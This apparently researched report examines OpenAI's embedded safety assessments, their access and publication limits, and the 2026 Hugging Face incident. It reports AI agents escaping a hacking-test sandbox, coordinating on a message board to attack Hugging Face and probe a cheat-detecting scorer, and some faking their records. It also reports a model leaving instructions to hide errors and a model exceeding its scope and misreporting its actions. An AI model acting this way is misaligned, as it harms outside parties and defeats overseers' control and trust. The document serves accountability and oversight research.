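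### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
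| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own interpretability tools, used inside OpenAI | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also a test of OpenAI's monitors | Copies of the model from different points in training; records of training, tests and monitoring | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
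| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | It cannot publish results about models used only internally |

(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.)

### Choosing the question

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A developer knows where its systems are weakest, so its suggestions can save evaluators time, but it also has a reason to steer them towards its systems' strengths.

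Apollo's assessment is built around four claims, and its job is to find out whether they are true:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claims this specific are useful because evidence could disprove them. But Apollo can examine them only for agreed models and periods, so the scope can still be narrowed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who had seen only the weeks before that began could have honestly reported finding no such instructions.

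METR has more freedom. Within the chosen training run, it decides what to look for, which searches to run and how to try to bring out bad behaviour. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The scope of METR's assessment of OpenAI's monitors was still under discussion in mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

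GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's four agreements cover alignment well and monitoring in part, but none has agents' permissions as its announced subject. Many readers would consider that gap material after the July attack on Hugging Face.

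### Access, time and people

Evaluators may lack the access they need to answer a question about a model's safety. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to OpenAI, red-teaming had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that final configuration. Anyone who read only that the institute had tested GPT-5.5 could have thought it had approved the version on sale.

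Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises a public account of what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. That account will let readers distinguish tests that Transluce chose to skip from tests that OpenAI prevented.

Limited time can restrict an investigation as much as limited access. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site and were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the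 agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time would have let the researchers check more of the agents' work, although the records were so large that it would not have solved the problem.

Interviews with employees can reveal tests and problems that evaluators would not think to ask about. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can suggest employees to interview but may talk freely only to those OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

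Who picks the interviewees can affect what evaluators learn. Suppose five of a company's 200 researchers know that it dropped an awkward test. Evaluators who interview 20 researchers at random have a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, that chance can be zero, even if everyone interviewed answers honestly. An employee who has to go through the company before speaking to an evaluator may also decide to stay silent.

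Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show what researchers thought of a test before anyone drafted a public account of it. They also contain much private and commercial information unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably offer searches on agreed subjects instead of access to the whole archive.

Transluce staff also need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Some screening is therefore reasonable, but a developer could also use it to turn away its best-informed critics. An evaluator can guard against this by publishing how many of its nominees the developer rejected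 and why.

### Who pays

Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes the most obvious reason to please the client. But OpenAI provides the devices and workspace and pays for computing, and the computing budget limits the number of trials.

Other assessors' relationships with a developer can be harder to separate from business. Mowshowitz notes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The main purpose of Goodfire's work here is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which supports his view. This work is valuable, but it is closer to internal quality control than to an independent check, so it is misleading to count Goodfire as one of four outside assessors without noting the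 difference.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the rules on funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own costs.

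### Reviewing the draft

An evaluator can have excellent access to a model but weak rights to publish its findings. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had given it the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers knew that OpenAI could have blocked anything it objected to.

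That summer METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. According to CNA, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers of such a summary cannot tell whether a missing subject was unimportant, untested or redacted.

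The November agreements are better on this point. Infobae and UA.News reported that OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes in support of its conclusions, and Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, confirms this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

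The strength of the ban on removing unfavourable findings depends on how "confidential" is defined. A failed test usually involves some confidential detail, such as the wording of a prompt or the design of a filter. If OpenAI had that detail removed, Apollo could still report the failure, but outsiders would have to trust the report without seeing the evidence.

Apollo accepted another restriction that matters at least as much. It cannot publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company abandoned a test after bad early results. If the records don't show this and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a mistaken rumour and puts OpenAI on record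 when it confirms something, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of the facts that are hardest to establish any other way.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, except that OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. That category is broad, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce can state publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

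It also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If it found that OpenAI's tests for deception work on four released models but miss deception in an internal one, the public report could include only the results for the four released models. This restriction is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated aim of focusing these first assessments on models during training and internal use.

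The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's managers cannot settle. Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. This protects against a manager who wants to suppress a result, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment. No regulator or outside arbitrator has a role in the published terms.

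In its September principles, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible when a report would show attackers how to get past a safeguard. But by the time readers see the report, the company can say that it has fixed everything. OpenAI said this after the summer review about the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A report should therefore include the date the evaluators told the company about each flaw and whether anyone outside the company has checked the fix.

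### Broken promise or first step

Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. He is right about Transluce's part of the programme, since Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He thinks this looks like a retreat, but hopes he is wrong.

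Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what outsiders examine, or give each assessor different terms. The objection to OpenAI's control is strong. Different terms are easier to defend, because an evaluator studying a training run needs different records from one reviewing a set of tests.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz himself welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable subjects without being forced to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* instead describes OpenAI as admitting that political pressure forced it to act. But in the sentence the article quotes,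 OpenAI says only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord, which is voluntary.

The agreements clearly improve on OpenAI's terms in June and July. Apollo and Transluce can see training records and unreleased models, and they can tell the public how redactions affected their conclusions. But the agreements fall short of the September pledge and of what Anthropic has given METR. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in 2027, though they have not agreed on the details. It will be easier to judge then whether the pilots lead to more.

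GovAI's recommendations are more demanding than either stage. They call for detailed public reports at least every quarter, clear ways to escalate a dispute, and continuous assessments, which can show what happens after a six-week pilot would have ended.

### Matching access to the claim

Few evaluators need as much access as a company's employees have. A laboratory checking the doses a medicine chatbot recommends, for example, would learn little from the company's training code. Brundage and colleagues allowed for this in January 2026 with their AI Assurance Levels, which give auditors more access at each higher level.

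Anthropic now sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

Evaluators who see the least have the fewest secrets to reveal, so it is odd that they have the weakest right to publish. Anthropic may have a good reason for this in biology, where a result can itself be dangerous. On other subjects, evaluators with narrow access should be free to publish whatever they find, and the developer should have to justify each removal.

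### Making evaluators less dependent

The easiest remedy is to publish the terms of the evaluation. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If a test was left out, disclosure stops readers from assuming that someone ran it, though it doesn't make up for the omission. An evaluator who has to publish bad terms may also find it easier to refuse them.

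Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the evaluator for each job, so that an evaluator who reported an embarrassing failure would not lose the next contract. Illinois's annual audit lacks this protection because the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Evaluators paid through a fund would still need the developer's permission to see the models, so separate payment helps most when a law or contract also guarantees access. Nonprofits that cover their own costs avoid a conflict of interest with the developer, but they depend on donors and may not be able to afford long assessments.

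Fixed publication rights would help readers more than either of these measures. An agreement should list the few kinds of information that the developer may remove, allow the evaluator to describe and dispute each removal, and set a date after which the evaluator can publish even if the developer has not finished its repairs. Anthropic's agreement with METR already contains the first two terms. Some secrets will be hard to classify, and the exemption for a model's architecture could cover a finding about a dangerous design choice. An outsider with access to the full report should therefore settle disputes.

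The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could make such terms a condition of accreditation. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's demands can look for another that asks for less. If every accredited evaluator had to remain free to disclose redactions, developers could not avoid that term by switching evaluators, provided that customers or regulators insisted on accredited ones. The body could start with rules about independence, access and publication, and leave disputed testing methods until later. It would have to avoid entry requirements that only large consulting firms can meet, since those firms are the most likely to have other business with the companies they assess.

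## When a missed failure surfaces or the system changes

Even an independent evaluator with full access can report only on the system as it was during the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as models, the software around them and users' habits change. A clean result also becomes weaker evidence of safety when someone publishes a new way past the chatbot's filter, even if the company has changed nothing.

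### Conditions and triggers

A report can state the conditions under which its conclusion holds and the events that end it. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, hold extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring to catch configuration drift. For the medicine chatbot, the list might look like this:

| Condition | Event that ends it | Response |
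|---|---|---|
| The website uses version 4.2 with the filter setting tested in March | A new model, instruction or filter setting | Repeat the dosing test before the change goes live |
| The chatbot has no tools | The company connects it to customers' records | Write a new threat model, then test again |
| Customers ask only about adults | A monthly sample contains questions about children | Test those questions or block them |
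| Nobody knows a trick that produces dangerous doses | Someone reports one | Try it at once and warn the pharmacy if it works |
| The test is less than six months old | The date passes | Repeat the test |

The pharmacy can't see the filter setting, so the company has to agree to tell it about changes.

Suppose the company wants to relax the filter. In March, with the filter on, the evaluators found that at most 0.1% of replies contained a dangerous dose. If the filter stopped nine in ten dangerous replies, up to 1% of the model's replies could have been dangerous before filtering. A relaxed filter that stops only half of them would let through up to 0.5%, five times the pharmacy's limit. This change is material, so the company should repeat the test before making it.

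If the company changes only the colour of the chat window, it can log the change and leave the March result in force. A new greeting needs more thought, even if the model never receives it as input. For example, "Ask me about your family's medicines" would invite questions about children, which the evaluators never tested. Small changes can also add up, so the list includes an expiry date.

### The attack on Hugging Face

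The best-known failure of 2026 involved the assumption that a test would stay contained. In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

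The testing had relied on several assumptions:

- The environment would keep agents off the internet. OpenAI had tested it, but not against the flaws that the agents discovered.
- Agents working on separate tasks would not communicate.
- Containment would be enough without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Its monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered many training runs but not these evaluations.
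- An agent that could not solve a task would fail it without causing trouble elsewhere. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

All four assumptions failed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were apparently trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

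ExploitGym was designed to measure whether a model can exploit a given flaw, not whether it would attack an outside company when it got stuck. Even a perfectly accurate score would not have helped anyone predict such an attack.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents, and on July 20 they connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

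That first statement described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The August report instead calls it a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A reader in July could reasonably have thought the model was about to become a product.

The independent investigation covered June 26 to July 13. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's own account to judge how it handled the early warnings.

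### What changed in testing

OpenAI now requires reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. When an alert of the highest severity arrives, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also adding independent layers of isolation, so that a single broken barrier should not let an agent escape.

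A smaller incident tested these changes on September 20, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Detection was far quicker than in July, but stopping the run was slow compared with the 30-minute rule, although that rule covers only the most severe alerts.

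OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result is good evidence that they would catch a repeat but much weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

The same caution applies to an evaluation that OpenAI built after the attack, which tests whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Readers need the number of trials to interpret that zero. A developer can also fix the failure it has just seen and still have a model that is worse in some other situation. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute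 found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations of a different kind.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September, after internal tests found that the model sometimes exceeded its authorised scope and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

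According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the published account did not name them. The model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Persistence is useful to customers, but it also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that tested only for laziness would have recorded the change as progress.

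In this case OpenAI had planned for the failure, measured it and acted on the result. That doesn't show its tests would catch every serious fault. Outsiders also can't tell how far the model fell short without the names and scores of the two evaluations. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Customers would need the successor's scores on the same two evaluations to learn whether the fault is gone.

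A release decision protects people only from models that a developer plans to release. The prototype behind most of the July attack was never going to be released, so it needed a safety check before testing began.

### Missed failure or deficient evaluation

An evaluator can do everything right and still miss a failure. Even a 2,995-question test will pass about five in every 100 chatbots that give a dangerous dose once in 1,000 replies. An evaluation is deficient only if a competent evaluator, with the information available at the time, would have done it differently. Four questions help decide whether an evaluation was deficient.

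**Was the harm foreseeable?** The evaluator needed to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact route to it. OpenAI describes the attack as the result of a rare and unexpected combination of events, and the agents did use previously unknown flaws. California alleges in its lawsuit that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state also notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Even without hindsight, an evaluator could expect that an agent told to hack one system might try to hack another, especially with its safeguards off.

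**Would accepted methods have found it?** Ordinary security checks might well have missed the unknown flaws. But OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning in other work and could have done the same in its hacking tests. It is unclear how much those monitors would have caught before OpenAI improved them.

**Did the developer disclose the gap?** If a developer announces that it does not monitor certain tests, others can object before anything goes wrong. OpenAI explained the gap in its August reports, after the attack. Its dispute with California is partly about what it had told the public earlier.

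**Did anyone follow up the warning signs?** This is the hardest question for OpenAI to answer well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's report that it had missed several signs and failed to act on them. The main ones were these:

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The managers who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication |
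| June 27 | Suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and another message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Evidence that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, repaired it and let hacking tests resume on July 7 |

The June responders had already identified a message board, yet eight days later the managers in charge did not understand its importance. This was a failure to pass on information, and preventing it required no new testing method. OpenAI's two August documents differ slightly on how serious it was. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary uses "should have".

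By OpenAI's own account, its original check of the test environment may have been reasonable, even though it missed unknown flaws. Its decision to keep testing without better monitoring after June 27, and certainly after July 5, is much harder to defend. New evidence could change this judgement in either direction.

### Judging without hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A security team may deal with hundreds of alerts a month, nearly all of them harmless, but after a break-in people remember the one that signaled it.

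Investigators can reduce this bias by reconstructing what each person knew on each date. They could give the June 27 alert to engineers at another company, mixed with 20 harmless alerts from the same month, and ask which runs they would stop. If most would let the run continue, the on-call staff made an ordinary decision that turned out badly. The evidence from July 5 should be easier to judge, because by then staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service.

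Good luck can also distort judgement. A company that tests the wrong version of its chatbot has done a deficient evaluation, even if no customer is ever hurt. Investigators will miss such cases if they look only at disasters, so they should also examine some evaluations that nobody has complained about.

METR has called for AI companies to track incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models involved and their training data. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Broader access would let researchers check the part of the July account that the first investigation didn't cover.

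### When a claim needs correcting

One bad outcome does not necessarily contradict a safety claim. If the medicine chatbot gives 100,000 replies a month, a claim of "at most 0.1%" allows for up to 100 dangerous doses a month. The company should still fix any it learns of.

If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain five or more failures only about 0.4% of the time. If the company finds five in such a sample, it has to find the cause. If the evaluators used a wrong maximum dose when they marked the March test, the evidence never supported the claim, and the company should correct the claim. If the March test was sound but the company changed the model in May, the claim was justified when the company made it but no longer is. Readers need to know which happened, because a marking error may also affect the results for other products that the same evaluators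 tested.

International Standard on Auditing 560 covers facts that auditors discover after a company has issued its accounts. The auditor does not have to keep looking for mistakes. But if the auditor learns of a fact that might have changed the audit report, the auditor must discuss it with the managers and decide whether the accounts need amending. If the managers amend them, the auditor checks what they are doing to inform everyone who received the old version, and issues a new report that draws attention to the change. If the managers refuse to act, the auditor must try to stop people from relying on the old report.

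American state laws on advanced AI mainly require developers to report the incident. California gives developers 15 days after they discover a "critical safety incident" to tell the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, and Illinois also sets a deadline.

These deadlines apply only to events that meet the legal definition. In California, most qualifying events involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the July agents experimented with faking their own records, so lawyers could argue either way on whether the attack qualified. A wrong dose from the medicine chatbot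 would almost certainly not qualify.

None of the three state laws expressly requires a developer to correct a safety claim that an incident has disproved. A developer could report an incident to California confidentially and leave "extensive testing found no serious risk" in its old model report. Repeating that sentence to customers after learning that it was false could break California's rule against misleading statements.

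The EU's code of practice comes closer to the auditors' rule. A signatory must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a risk. A serious incident, a near miss or a new tool can be enough. The update must include a log of what changed and why. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The code requires a developer to send the AI Office a corrected case, but it doesn't guarantee that a hospital relying on the earlier claim will hear about the correction.

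Developers can fill this gap voluntarily. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the blogger Dubach argues that revising an account is no failure in itself, provided that the changes carry a date and nobody makes them silently. A correction should leave the old claim visible, state what was wrong with it and when the developer found out, and go directly to customers who relied on it. For the medicine chatbot, it might read:

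> Correction, June 12. In March we reported that at most 0.1% of replies contained a dangerous dose. On June 9 we learned that our markers had used the wrong limit for one medicine. We withdraw the March figure and have blocked questions about that medicine. We are marking all 3,000 replies again and will publish the result by June 26.
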